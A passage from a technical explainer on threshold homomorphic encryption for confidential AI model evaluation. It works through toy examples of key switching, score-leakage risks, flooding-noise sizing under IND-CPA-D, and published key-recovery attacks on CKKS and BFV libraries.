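The evaluator cannot repeat a computation that uses the owner's plaintext weights, and it should not receive the unmodified result, which would reveal them. For example, if the owner multiplies the ciphertext (210, 549) by a weight of 4, the second half becomes 148 modulo 1024. The evaluator knows the original 549, so it can work out that the weight is 4, the only multiplier that gives 148. The owner therefore has to add a fresh encryption of zero and extra noise before returning the result. Two honest runs then produce different ciphertexts, so even a trusted third party with the weights could not check the result by repeating the computation and comparing hashes.

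The evaluator needs a proof of correct evaluation, a short piece of data that lets it check, without repeating the computation, that the owner followed the agreed program. Such proofs are difficult to make for homomorphic encryption because most proof systems work in large finite fields, while ciphertexts are polynomials with a composite modulus, and the program repeatedly rounds them to control noise.

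Cascudo, Costache and colleagues (2026), in *Batch, Pack, and Prove*, report proofs for CKKS on three small neural networks, each with 30 inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs. Each run classifies 4,096 samples. The largest network needs 192 ciphertext multiplications. Proving that its rounding steps stayed within their limits took 5 minutes and 54 seconds on one processor thread. They estimate that an earlier method would have needed at least 80 minutes on up to 48 threads. They estimated the time for most of the rest of the proof from measurements of its components, and did not time the complete verification. One component of the proof alone is roughly 170 megabytes.

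These networks are tiny, and the method is not ready for a secret model. Cascudo and colleagues mention a server with a proprietary model, whose results the other side cannot recompute, but leave this case to future work. It would require zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing about the weights, and ciphertexts that also hide the weights. Cascudo and colleagues expect standard techniques to achieve both. *Laminate* (2025), by Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, covers BGV and BFV, and Alexandru and colleagues are considering it for an actively secure threshold scheme.

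Even a zero-knowledge proof shows only that *some* secret input leads to the result, as Viand and colleagues point out. In their example, a layer multiplies the data by weights w₁ and adds a bias w₂. A dishonest server can set w₁ to zero and choose any w₂. The output is then just w₂, and the proof is still valid.

In an evaluation, the harm depends on where the program ends. If it ends with the model's outputs, the owner can make up all of them. If it also grades the outputs against the encrypted answer key, a model with zero weights gives the same answer to every question and scores about 250 out of 1,000 when the four options are equally common. The owner cannot force a score of 950 that way, but it can use a better model than the one it agreed to submit. To prevent this, the owner can publish a commitment to its weights at the start, and the proof can also show that the weights match it.

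The key holders can build verification into decryption, as Viand and colleagues suggest for threshold schemes. Chaturvedi and colleagues do something similar for a client and a server by running both steps inside a garbled circuit, an encrypted program whose intermediate values stay hidden. The server cannot observe or control either step.

Until such proofs are practical, the owner could run the homomorphic computation in a secure enclave that attests to the program and to a hash of the weights. The evaluator then has to trust the chip maker for the score to be correct, but the questions stay encrypted even if the enclave leaks. Viand and colleagues note that enclaves can run modern schemes with little or no modification, although ciphertexts and evaluation keys are large relative to an enclave's memory.

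The evaluator can also limit the damage from a substituted ciphertext by being the only party that reads the result. The owner sends its partial decryption to the evaluator, which combines the two partial decryptions and never sends its own. If the owner has submitted an encrypted question instead of a score, the evaluator gets its own question back, and the owner learns only the figure that the evaluator publishes. That figure can still contain a hidden answer, as the 10 did in the example, but a score from 0 to 1,000 can carry at most about 10 bits. However, the evaluator can now misreport or withhold the score.

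### Who reads the score first

The same problem arises if both sides are supposed to get the score, because one side has to send its partial decryption first. If the owner sends its 481 plus noise, the evaluator can add its own 121, read the score of 11, and then withhold the 121 by claiming that its network has failed. The owner has then approved the release without getting the score. If the evaluator goes first, the owner can do the same.

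Commitments solve the equivalent problem in key generation but not in decryption, because a side can commit to its partial decryption and still refuse to reveal it after seeing the other side's.

No exchange between two parties can remove the problem completely. In 1986 Richard Cleve proved that two parties cannot toss a fair coin if one of them may stop early. A fair way to decrypt a ciphertext, so that either both sides read it or neither does, would let them toss one. Each would encrypt a random 0 or 1 under the joint key, they would decrypt the sum, and the coin would be heads if the sum was even. If one side stopped early, the other would toss a coin of its own.

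This is because the two sides take turns sending messages. At the start neither side can predict the coin, and at the end both know it, so at some point one side can predict it better than the other. If that side dislikes what it predicts, it can stop there. Using more rounds reduces this advantage, but Cleve showed that with r rounds it is still at least on the order of 1/r.

The two sides can use a neutral combiner. Both send it their partial decryptions over encrypted channels, and it adds them up and announces the score to both at once. The combiner holds no key share, so it cannot decrypt anything else. It has a much smaller role than the trusted intermediary that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, which would see the whole evaluation. They expect such an intermediary to be politically difficult because owners would have to give up some control.

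A dishonest combiner can still delay the announcement, or pass the owner's partial decryption to the evaluator and discard the one the evaluator sent. The sides can discourage this with a deadline and a deposit, as Zama does with its operators, but a deposit works only if it is worth more to a side than suppressing a bad score. Receipts for each message would show who had delivered on time.

### Re-encrypting the score for a named recipient

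Collective key switching can deliver the score without revealing it to the combiner. The key holders convert the score ciphertext from the joint key to the recipient's own key without decrypting it. Mouchet and colleagues give a version that needs only the recipient's public key, so the recipient can stay offline during the conversion.

The recipient here is an outside body that will publish the score. Its secret key is 3 and its public key is (217, 652), since 217·3 + 1 = 652. With the signs used in the earlier examples, the protocol runs as follows:

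1. Each side picks a small random mask uᵢ and multiplies both halves of the recipient's public key by it.
2. It subtracts its partial decryption, a·sᵢ, from the second half.
3. It adds a little noise to the first half and flooding noise to the second, and publishes both.
4. Anyone adds up the first halves to get the first half of the new ciphertext. Adding the second halves to the old b gives the other half.
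5. The recipient decrypts the new ciphertext with its own key.

Both masks are 1 in this example:

| | First half (mod 1024) | Second half (mod 1024) |
|---|---|---|
| Score ciphertext under the joint key | 301 | 285 |
| Owner's message | 217 + 1 = 218 | 652 − 481 + 4 = 175 |
| Evaluator's message | 217 + 0 = 217 | 652 − 121 − 2 = 529 |
| Ciphertext for the recipient | 218 + 217 = 435 | 285 + 175 + 529 = 989 |

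The recipient computes 989 − 435·3, which is 708 modulo 1024, and rounds 708/64 to 11. The two partial decryptions removed the joint key from the ciphertext, and the masked copies of the public key put the recipient's key in its place. The noise grew from 3 to 4, which is still well below the limit of 32.

Neither side can read the new ciphertext, so neither knows the score when it decides whether to contribute. Either side can still refuse, but not because the score is bad, unless it has worked out the score some other way. Cleve's limit still applies, but the recipient now reads the score first and could withhold it.

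The step takes little computation and communication. Mouchet and colleagues measured about 25 milliseconds of computation and 3.15 megabytes of traffic per party, with 16,384 coefficients and a 438-bit modulus. The traffic is about an eighth of that needed to generate the encryption and relinearization keys.

Anyone who helps switch a ciphertext to another person's key is helping that person decrypt it, so a switch needs the same approval as any other release. The signed request should include a hash of the recipient's public key, and both sides should confirm that key with the recipient directly before signing. Otherwise the owner could substitute its own public key and receive the score alone.

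The recipient can use a new key pair for each release and publish the secret key with the score. Anyone with the record can then decrypt (435, 989) and confirm that the result is 11. Publishing this key does not endanger the other side's share, because the security argument of Mouchet and colleagues covers a recipient that colludes with one side. The check does not prove that both sides computed their messages correctly. As in an ordinary joint decryption, a side that adds 64 to its second half raises the score by one, and only a proof of correct decryption would reveal this.

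### What successive scores reveal

Two scores can together reveal something that neither reveals alone, even if both sides followed the procedure for each. Suppose a model answers 734 out of 1,000 questions correctly. The evaluator then withdraws one question and asks for a new score, which is 733 out of 999. The model must have answered the withdrawn question correctly, because otherwise the number of correct answers would have stayed at 734.

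The evaluator can repeat this for other questions. It can also change the encrypted answer key to find out which option the model chose. If it changes the key for one question from option 0 to option 2 and the score rises by one, the model answered 2. The evaluator can therefore learn individual answers even though the owner agreed to release only totals.

Repeating questions makes this much faster. The evaluator puts one question into the test once, a second question twice, a third four times, and so on, up to a ninth question 256 times, which fills 511 places. If the score is 338, which is 256 + 64 + 16 + 2, the model got the second, fifth, seventh and ninth questions right and the others wrong. At nine marks per release, the evaluator learns all 1,000 marks in 112 releases. The owner cannot see the repetition because the questions are encrypted.

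An owner can similarly learn about the test by changing the model. The owner could submit a second version that answers like the first, except that it picks option 0 whenever a question mentions photosynthesis. If the score changes, the test contains such a question. The score of a model that always picks option 0 reveals how many correct answers are option 0.

### Rounding, limits and random noise

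Rounding to the nearest ten would slow the evaluator down but not stop it. Both 734 and 733 would become 730, which hides the model's result on the withdrawn question. But the evaluator can first add a question that it knows the model gets right, which raises the total to 735 and the published score to 740. If it then withdraws the other question, the published score drops back to 730 only if the model had answered that question correctly. Finding a rounding boundary takes at most about ten releases, and after that the evaluator can test one question per release.

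The sides could also forbid a new test that differs from an earlier one by only a few questions. To enforce this, the owner must know which questions each test contains, even though it cannot read them. The evaluator can encrypt a fixed bank of questions once. Each release can then use a public list with a one for every question that counts and a zero for the rest, and the program multiplies each question's mark by its entry in the list.

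Requiring a minimum difference between any two tests still doesn't protect individual answers. Suppose the evaluator requests a score for all 1,000 questions, one for the first 500, and one for the next 499. Any two of these tests differ by at least 500 questions. If the scores are 734, 371 and 362, the model must have answered the last question correctly, because 734 − 371 − 362 = 1. A safer rule is to use the whole question bank every time and release one score per model version. The evaluator then has no scores for subsets to subtract, although a model owner with many versions can still probe the test.

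A cap on the number of releases limits how much either side can learn. If each exact score reveals about 10 bits, five releases reveal at most about 50, however cleverly someone chooses the tests or models. The ledger makes the cap easy to enforce. The cap does not control *which* bits the scores reveal, and these could be the marks for the questions that matter most.

Differential privacy protects each question by adding random noise to the score. A release is ε-differentially private if, for any two lists of marks that differ in a single question, every possible published result is at most e^ε times as likely with one list as with the other. For a count in which each question appears once, adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough. This distribution is symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero.

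With ε = 0.1, the scale is 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 questions. The true scores of 734 and 733 might come out as 743 and 729, and the evaluator could infer almost nothing about the withdrawn question from the difference of 14. Suppose the evaluator thought there was a 50% chance that the model had answered that question correctly. Exact scores would raise this to 100%, but the noisy scores can raise it to at most 52.5%, because only the first score includes the question.

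The loss of accuracy is moderate on a test of this size. A score of 734 already has a statistical uncertainty of about 14 questions, because a different sample of 1,000 questions would give a slightly different result. The noise raises the total uncertainty from about 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points. On a test with 100 questions, the same noise would amount to 14 percentage points and make the score nearly useless.

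The protection weakens with every release that includes the question, because the values of ε add up. After ten such releases, the 50% could rise to 73%. Duplicates in the bank weaken it much more. If a question appears 256 times, its mark changes the score by 256, and noise of 14 cannot hide that. To rule this out, the program would have to compare the encrypted questions with each other, or an auditor whom both sides trust would have to inspect the bank.

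If one side draws the noise alone, it can subtract the noise to recover the exact score, or choose a value that changes the published one. If each side draws its own noise and adds it in encrypted form, neither can remove the other's, but the standard deviation rises to 20 and a dishonest owner can still add 30 to its score. (The flooding noise in a BFV decryption can't serve as this noise, because rounding removes it.) The easiest solution is for the neutral recipient of a key switch to decrypt the exact score and add the noise before publishing. The recipient must then keep its secret key and the exact score secret, so the sides lose the public check on the result and have to trust the recipient to report it honestly.

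## How much noise a partial decryption needs

In the first joint decryption, the evaluator could recover the owner's share, 5, by dividing the unmasked partial decryption, 481, by a = 301 modulo 1024. Now suppose the owner adds flooding noise of 7 before sending its result, and the evaluator adds −9:

| Step | Calculation (mod 1024) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's partial decryption | 481 + 7 | 488 |
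| Evaluator's partial decryption | 121 − 9 | 112 |
| Sum | 488 + 112 | 600 |
| b minus the sum | 285 − 600 | 709 |
| Division by Δ | 709/64 ≈ 11.08 | 11 |

The score is still 11. If the evaluator tries the same division on 488, it gets 648 instead of 5.

In the toy scheme, the evaluator could still try every share between −8 and 8, and only 5 gives a product close to 488. That search is infeasible when the share is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients. The owner's message then has the form a·s₁ plus noise, and recovering s₁ from it is the LWE problem again. Quite small noise would be enough to protect s₁ if the evaluator had only this message, but the evaluator also has the score ciphertext, its own share and, after decryption, the score.

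### What the evaluator can work out

Call the owner's flooding noise d₁. The score ciphertext satisfies b = a·s₁ + a·s₂ + Δ·m + e, so the owner's message is

a·s₁ + d₁ = b − a·s₂ − Δ·m − (e − d₁)

With the numbers above, this is 285 + 903 − 704 − (3 − 7) = 488. The evaluator knows everything except e − d₁, so it can solve for that and get −4. Apart from the score, this is all it learns from the owner's message. If the owner adds no noise, the evaluator learns the ciphertext noise, e = 3.

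The evaluator's own noise of −9 does not protect the owner, because the evaluator can subtract it. Each key holder therefore has to add enough noise to protect its share even if all the others collude.

In ordinary BFV decryption, rounding removes the ciphertext noise before anyone except the key holder sees it. Threshold BFV has an additional leak because whoever combines the partial decryptions sees the value before rounding. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) writes this value as Δ·m plus the ciphertext noise plus the flooding noise.

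### Why the ciphertext noise is sensitive

The noise in a fresh ciphertext depends on the secret key s. As in the section on key generation, a party encrypts with random polynomials u, f and g, and the resulting noise is u·e + g − s·f, where e is now the noise in the public key. The party knows u, f and g.

For example, suppose the joint public key (389, 781) has secret key s = 2 and noise 3. The evaluator encrypts two numbers under it, both with u = 1 and g = 0, but with f = 1 for the first and f = −1 for the second. The noises are 3 − 2 = 1 and 3 + 2 = 5. If the evaluator learns both noises exactly, it can halve their difference to get 2, the joint secret key.

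Real keys have thousands of unknown coefficients, but each exact noise value gives another linear equation in them. Passelègue and Stehlé point out in *Low Communication Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) that someone who knows the plaintext can subtract it to get the noise, collect enough equations and solve for the key by Gaussian elimination.

The noise also depends on the numbers in the computation, because multiplying two ciphertexts multiplies each one's noise by the other's message. Passelègue and Stehlé use this to build two computations of m₁m₂ + m₃m₄ with the same result and very different noise. In the first, all four messages are 0, and in the second they are 3, 3, 3 and −3, so the result is 0 both times. If the four ciphertexts have noises 3, −1, 2 and 4, the final noise is less than 1 in the first case and about 12 in the second, so anyone who sees it can tell which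 messages went in.

If the owner computes with plaintext weights, the noise reveals something about the weights too, because each weight multiplies the noise along with the message. In a real network, the noise in the score mixes the effects of many weights, so a single release would reveal little about any one of them. But the evaluator could choose its questions to learn more.

A scheme has circuit privacy if the noise does not depend on the computation that produced the ciphertext. The definition in the slides for Passelègue and Stehlé's paper requires this even against someone who has the secret key. Standard BFV and CKKS do not have circuit privacy. An owner can approximate it by adding large noise and a fresh encryption of zero to its result, as described in the section on approval.

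### IND-CPA-D, a security definition with decryptions

The usual security definition for encryption is IND-CPA, which stands for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. The attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to guess which. It never sees a decryption. In 2021 Li and Micciancio introduced a stronger version, IND-CPA-D, for homomorphic schemes whose users share decrypted results. It works like a game:

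1. A referee generates the keys and secretly tosses a coin.
2. The attacker submits pairs of messages. For each pair, it receives an encryption of the first message if the coin came up heads and of the second if it came up tails.
3. The attacker asks the referee to compute functions on these ciphertexts.
4. It may ask for the decryption of any ciphertext for which both versions of the messages give the same result. The referee refuses all others, because their decryptions would simply give the coin away.
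5. The attacker guesses the coin.

The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than 50%.

In step 4, the attacker already knows the correct result, so an exact decryption tells it nothing. But CKKS returns the result plus noise, and the noise can leak information. In the last example, both versions give 0, but a noise of 12 means tails. Li and Micciancio found that such decryptions can even reveal the entire key. Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025), in *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping*, note that two 2024 papers extended the problem to exact schemes, including BFV and TFHE, which in practice sometimes decrypt wrongly.

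The definition covers only honestly computed ciphertexts. It does not cover an owner who submits a disguised test question in place of the score. No amount of flooding noise would help in that case, because flooding hides only the noise in a ciphertext, and the question is the message. The definition also does not guarantee that plaintext weights stay secret, because the attacker in the game chooses the functions.

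Passelègue and Stehlé treat IND-CPA-D as a special case of threshold security. In the threshold setting the attacker also holds some of the shares and sees every partial decryption. Their definition requires a simulator, a program that produces convincing partial decryptions without the honest holder's share. If one exists, the attacker cannot learn anything from the real partial decryptions that it could not have worked out from its own shares and the result.

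The simulator applies the earlier equation to the score and the evaluator's share, which gives 285 + 903 − 704 = 484. It then adds random noise and presents the result as the owner's message. The real owner adds its noise to 481. The two values differ by the ciphertext noise, 3, so the owner is safe if its noise is so wide that nobody can tell whether it is centred on 481 or 484.

### Three ways to measure the shift

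Suppose the flooding noise has a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation σ of 30. (The toy modulus has no room for this, but the arithmetic is the same with a larger one.) Cryptographers have used three measures of how visible a shift of 3 is:

| Measure | One release | 100 releases | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical distance | 0.040 | 100 · 0.040 = 4.0 | No guarantee, since a distance can never exceed 1 |
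| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | 3²/(2·30²) = 0.005 | 100 · 0.005 = 0.5 | Statistical distance of at most √(0.5/2) = 0.5 |
| Rényi divergence | exp(3²/30²) ≈ 1.01 | 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 | Unlikely events stay unlikely |

The statistical distance, the simplest of the three, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. If it is 0.040, an attacker who sees one release can guess which distribution it came from at most 52% of the time. Asharov and colleagues used this measure in their 2012 threshold scheme. Reducing the distance to about 2^(−λ), where λ is the desired number of bits of security, requires flooding noise about 2^λ times as large as the ciphertext noise. With λ = 128 and a ciphertext noise of 3, the flooding noise would have 39 or 40 decimal digits.

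In return, the guarantee gives the full simulation property, even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The distances add up over several releases, so 1,024 releases at 2^(−128) each give a total distance of at most 2^(−118).

Adding up statistical distances, however, gives a looser bound than necessary. The KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, also adds up over releases, even if the attacker chooses each request after seeing the previous answers. But only the total has to be converted to a statistical distance, and the conversion takes a square root, so a hundred releases increase the bound by a factor of 10.

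The square root comes from averaging. An attacker who sees the same value 100 times, each time with fresh noise, can shrink the noise by a factor of 10 by averaging the results. The noise therefore has to be 10 times as wide to hide the value as well as it would if the attacker saw it only once.

### The formula of Li and colleagues

*Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio and colleagues, 2022) uses the KL divergence to work out how much Gaussian noise makes CKKS secure under IND-CPA-D. The standard deviation is

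σ = √(24·n·α) · 2^(s/2) · t

Here n is the ring dimension (the number of coefficients in a polynomial), α is the number of releases (Li and colleagues write q), s is the number of bits of statistical security, and t is the largest noise that the computation could produce in the ciphertext. The √n is there because every coefficient may be shifted, and the 24 comes from the proof.

People often quote the formula without t, as √(24nα)·2^(s/2), and give the result in bits. For n = 2¹⁵, one release and s = 30, the square root is about 887, and multiplying by 2¹⁵ gives about 29 million, or 24.8 bits. For 1,024 releases and s = 64, the square root is about 28,400, and multiplying by 2³² gives 46.8 bits, which matches the 46.79 bits that Li and colleagues list. They do not list s = 30, but their figure of 25.79 bits for s = 32 is consistent with the first result, because two more bits of security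 require one more bit of noise.

These figures are added to the bits of noise already in the ciphertext to get the size of the flooding noise. If the score ciphertext can have up to 20 bits of noise, the first case needs a standard deviation of 2^44.8, and a standard deviation of 2^25 would barely cover the ciphertext noise. OpenFHE has used a default of only 20 bits for threshold decryption.

The formula makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Quadrupling α doubles √α, so four times as many releases cost one more bit. For n = 2¹⁵, the number of extra bits is:

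| Statistical security s | 1 release | 32 releases | 1,024 releases | 32,768 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.8 | 27.3 | 29.8 | 32.3 |
| 48 | 33.8 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 41.3 |
| 64 | 41.8 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 49.3 |
| 128 | 73.8 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 81.3 |

In *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*, Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) checked the square root with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. They show that if the flooding noise is γ times as wide as the bound on the ciphertext noise, flooding adds at most √(αn)/(2γ) to the attacker's chance of winning the game. For 1,024 releases and 46.8 bits, the increase is at most about 2^(−35). The check assumes that the bound on the ciphertext noise always holds, and it does not cover threshold protocols or any particular set of CKKS parameters.

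### What s bits of statistical security mean

Encryption schemes usually aim for 128 bits of security, meaning that the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Li and colleagues keep this target for the encryption itself but allow a smaller s for the flooding. They want a wide margin for the encryption because computational attacks improve with faster hardware and new algorithms. The limit on what the noise reveals is statistical, so it holds however much computing power an attacker has. With 1,024 releases, choosing s = 64 instead of 128 reduces the noise by 32 bits.

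Li and colleagues define the attacker's advantage with a square, so the attacker's edge over a coin toss can be much larger than 2^(−s). An attacker who always guesses and is right with probability β has advantage (2β − 1)². With s = 30 this can be as high as 2^(−30), so 2β − 1 can be 2^(−15), and the attacker can be right about 50.0015% of the time. Another attacker who almost always stays silent, but is certain of the answer once in about a billion attempts, has the same advantage. With s = 64, the first attacker's edge over a coin toss falls to about one in 8.6 billion.

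Whether s = 30 is enough depends on the stakes. It may well be enough for a single release between two organisations that will never use the key again. Li and colleagues recommend a much larger s for protocols that run many times, because the attacker gets another chance each time the parties restart with a new key.

### Why the noise can't match the measured error

The bound t describes the worst case, and the actual noise is usually much smaller. PALISADE, the library that preceded OpenFHE, measured the noise during CKKS decryption and added flooding noise in proportion. It stored only real numbers in slots that can hold complex ones, so anything in the imaginary part had to be noise.

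Li and colleagues broke this defence with the function x₁² − x₂. They compared the inputs (0, 0) and (100, 10,000), which both give 0. The larger inputs produce more ciphertext noise, so PALISADE also added more flooding noise. With 1,024 slots, the largest error in the decrypted result averaged about 0.0000001 for the zeros and 0.000019 for the other pair, roughly 175 times as much. The width of the flooding noise therefore revealed information about the ciphertext noise it was meant to hide.

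The same would happen if an owner calculated t from its real weights. The sides should instead agree on the largest weight the program allows and calculate t from that, so the noise has the same width for every permitted model.

Li and colleagues also studied how much smaller the noise could be. For κ bits of security in the ordinary sense, with no separate s, their formula adds about κ/2 bits. They also give an attack that works unless the noise has at least about κ/4 bits minus a term that depends on n. For n = 2¹⁵ that term is about 22 bits, so with κ = 128 the attack only rules out noise below roughly 10 bits. The gap between the formula and this lower bound is wide, but the bound shows that the necessary noise grows exponentially with the security level. Passelègue and Stehlé could extend the bound to threshold BFV because its noise grows in the same way when ciphertexts are multiplied.

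### Rényi divergence and its narrower guarantee

In 2023 Katharina Boudgoust and Peter Scholl proposed much smaller noise for threshold decryption, based on the Rényi divergence. Boudgoust (2024), in *Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption from LWE*, defines it for two distributions P and Q as the sum of P(x)²/Q(x) over all x. For any event, such as an attacker recovering the key, it gives

P(event)² ≤ divergence · Q(event)

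In the simulated world, the attacker sees only flooding noise. If its chance of recovering the key there is 2^(−128) and the divergence is 2.7, its chance in the real world is at most about 2^(−63). The divergence therefore only has to stay below some constant, whereas the statistical distance has to be almost zero.

For Gaussian noise, the divergence stays at about 2.7 if σ = √(n·α)·t, which is the formula of Li and colleagues without the constant 24 and the factor 2^(s/2). With n = 2¹⁵ and α = 1,024 releases, σ is 12.5 bits larger than t, compared with 46.8 bits under their formula.

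The inequality is useful only for events that are very unlikely in the simulated world, such as recovering a key or guessing a whole message. It is too weak for guessing a coin flip, which the attacker gets right half the time by chance. Even with a divergence of just 1.01, the inequality allows a success rate of √(1.01 · 0.5), or 71%. With this guarantee, the owner cannot recover the evaluator's share, but it might still learn whether the first question is about photosynthesis.

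Boudgoust notes two weaknesses. The noise depends on the number of decryptions, so the parties have to set a limit in advance. The proof also no longer gives the simulation property, and covers only the attacks that a particular security game describes.

Boudgoust and Scholl proposed a transform meant to turn protection against guessing whole messages into protection against guessing coins. It encrypts a long random string and uses combinations of the string's bits to mask the real message. Passelègue and Stehlé built a counterexample, an artificial scheme with circuit privacy in which the noise after a computation is roughly the message times the secret key. To break a ciphertext (a, b), the attacker requests an encryption of the leading digits of a, then a computation on that encryption and the decryption of the result. The noise is now close to a·s, which the attacker subtracts from b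 to read the message.

No real scheme is built like this, so the attack threatens no existing system, but it shows that the proof was wrong. After hearing from Passelègue and Stehlé, Boudgoust and Scholl limited their claim to attackers who fix all their requests before they see the ciphertext they are trying to break. The narrower claim doesn't cover an evaluator that writes its second test after seeing the first score.

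The approach also relies on circuit privacy, since otherwise two computations with the same result can have very different noise. Circuit privacy depends on randomness added during the computation. If the owner runs the computation, it knows this randomness, so the randomness cannot protect the evaluator's share from the owner. If the two sides check the score ciphertext by recomputing it and comparing hashes, the computation must be deterministic, so a release with this check needs the larger flooding noise.

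Micciancio and Suhl, in *Simulation-Secure Threshold PKE from LWE with Polynomial Modulus*, achieve the full simulation property with small noise, but only for encryption without computation. Their analysis relies on the known noise distribution of a fresh ciphertext. After a homomorphic computation, the noise distribution depends on the data.

### What the noise costs

In BFV, rounding removes the flooding noise along with the ciphertext noise, so the score stays exact. The combined noise still has to fit into the gap between neighbouring messages, which requires a larger ciphertext modulus.

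Suppose messages are taken modulo 65,537 and the score ciphertext can have up to 20 bits of noise. Without flooding, the gap Δ has to be about 21 bits, so decryption needs a 37-bit modulus. Flooding for 1,024 releases at s = 64 adds 46.8 bits, and another 4 bits allow for the second key holder's noise and the tails of the Gaussian, which brings the modulus at decryption to about 88 bits. With a statistical-distance factor of 2¹²⁸ instead, it would be about 169 bits.

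These bits must still be available when the computation ends, so they add to what the computation uses. For a program that needs 438 bits, flooding raises the total to about 489. The Homomorphic Encryption Standard allows at most 438 bits for 16,384 coefficients at 128-bit security, because a larger modulus with the same encryption noise makes LWE easier to break. The two sides would have to either shorten the program by about one multiplication or move to 32,768 coefficients. With 32,768 coefficients, a ciphertext would take up 4.0 megabytes, compared with 1.8 without flooding and 2.0 if the number of coefficients could stay the same.

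Flooding is harder in TFHE because its ciphertexts normally use a much smaller modulus. Bootland and colleagues consider plain flooding good enough for BGV and BFV but use a subtler technique for TFHE.

In CKKS the flooding noise stays in the result, so it also reduces precision. Li and colleagues consider a library that computes with 64-bit numbers. If the application needs 32 bits of precision, the ciphertext noise and the flooding must share the remaining 32, so s can be at most about 32, which they think is probably too low for most uses. An application that needs only 16 bits of precision could choose an s of about 64, and using 128-bit numbers removes the problem.

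Rounding a total score between 0 and 1,000 correctly takes about 11 of the 64 bits, which leaves 53. Flooding for 1,024 releases at s = 64 uses 47 of those. That leaves 6 bits for the ciphertext noise, but even a fresh ciphertext of this size has about 10 bits of noise. At s = 48, 14 bits are left for noise, which is enough for a very short computation. For anything longer, the sides would need 128-bit numbers, or they could do the grading in BFV.

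### Choosing α and s

The sides have to choose the number of releases and the security level before they generate the key, since both affect the modulus. The number α covers every use of the joint key, including test decryptions and interactive refreshes. For example, five releases and eleven tests make 16 uses, which require a modulus two bits longer than a single use does. A computation with a thousand refreshes requires about five more bits than a single use. When the release ledger shows that the sides are approaching the limit, they have to generate a new key and encrypt their data again.

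For a fixed amount of noise, each bit of s that the sides give up doubles the number of releases they can make. With 46.8 bits of noise, they can make 1,024 releases at s = 64 or about 67 million at s = 48. The sides can rarely use that many, so it makes more sense to set a low limit on releases and use the remaining noise allowance for a higher s or, in CKKS, better precision.

*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) follows a simpler rule, which sets the variance of the flooding noise to 2^λ times that of the ciphertext noise. The standard deviation is then 2^(λ/2) times as large, or 64 bits larger for λ = 128. The rule is close to the formula of Li and colleagues, but it has no term for the ring dimension or the number of releases, so it can't be used to calculate how many releases a key can safely support.

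*A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* cites the criticism that IND-CPA-D is too cautious because it ignores what an application computes, which often leads to impractically large parameters. It also reports that flooding noise with a variance independent of λ can be enough. If this claim applies to every computation, it is hard to reconcile with the lower bound of Passelègue and Stehlé. It is more plausible for averaging, which mainly adds ciphertexts, because the noise from adding two ciphertexts does not depend on their messages.

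Adding up encrypted marks from several sites is a computation of that kind. Running a model doesn't qualify, nor does comparing encrypted answers with an encrypted key, because the comparison multiplies ciphertexts. For these two, the sides should use the worst-case bound and the full formula.

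## Attacks that recover the key from decrypted results

If the flooding noise is missing or too small, a decrypted result can reveal the whole secret key. Li and Micciancio demonstrated this for CKKS in 2021. Their attack is passive and uses only ciphertexts and the decrypted results that the key holder shares.

In the toy scheme, one ciphertext and its decryption are enough to recover the key. CKKS leaves no gap between messages, so an encryption of 500 with a = 301, noise 3 and key s = 2 has b = 301·2 + 500 + 3, or 81 modulo 1024. Decryption gives 503. Subtracting 503 from 81 gives 602 modulo 1024, which is a·s without any noise, and multiplying by 677, the inverse of 301 modulo 1024, gives the key, 2. If the key holder had rounded the result to 500 before sharing it, the same calculation would have given 1009 instead of 2.

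*HE-OFT* points out that the attacker doesn't have to know what the result should be. *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues, 2024) states that with real polynomials, one decryption is enough to recover the key if *a* has an inverse. Otherwise the attacker collects equations from several decryptions.

In response, Microsoft added a warning to its SEAL library against sharing decrypted CKKS results. The OpenFHE, HElib and HEAAN libraries started adding Gaussian flooding noise, and Lattigo started rounding the results, which has an equivalent effect.

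### Flooding sized for the average case

In 2024 Guo and colleagues attacked the flooding in OpenFHE, which relied on an estimate of the typical ciphertext noise instead of the worst case. If a program adds 100 ciphertexts that each have independent noise of about 3, positive and negative values largely cancel, and the total is typically about 30. If all 100 are copies of one ciphertext with noise 3, the total is 300. The attacker has the library calculate the flooding for independent ciphertexts and then adds up copies, so the actual noise is much larger than the estimate.

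In a second attack, the library estimated the noise for a sum of a few ciphertexts, but the attacker added many more. With some parameters, the flooding then hid too little to stop the attacker from recovering the key. Guo and colleagues concluded that only worst-case estimates are safe.

### Wrong answers from exact schemes

BFV, BGV and TFHE also have this weakness, although *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* recounts that until recently cryptographers believed only approximate schemes did. These three schemes round the noise away, so an attacker learns nothing new from a correct result. But rounding fails once the noise is too large, and the point at which it fails reveals how large the noise was at the start.

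In the toy scheme with Δ = 64, rounding fails when the noise exceeds 32. If an attacker adds ten copies of an encryption of zero with noise 3, the sum has noise 30 and still decrypts to 0. With eleven copies, the noise is 33 and the sum decrypts to 1. The original noise therefore lies between 32/11 and 32/10, so it is 3. Once the attacker knows the noise in enough ciphertexts, they can solve for the key.

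In 2024 Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes*, used this principle to recover full keys on an ordinary laptop. They assumed an attacker that can choose which additions to run and see the decrypted results. Some of their runs:

| Library and scheme | Numbers in the key | Nominal security | Decryptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, BFV | 4,096 | 227 bits | 664,138 | 1 min 20 s |
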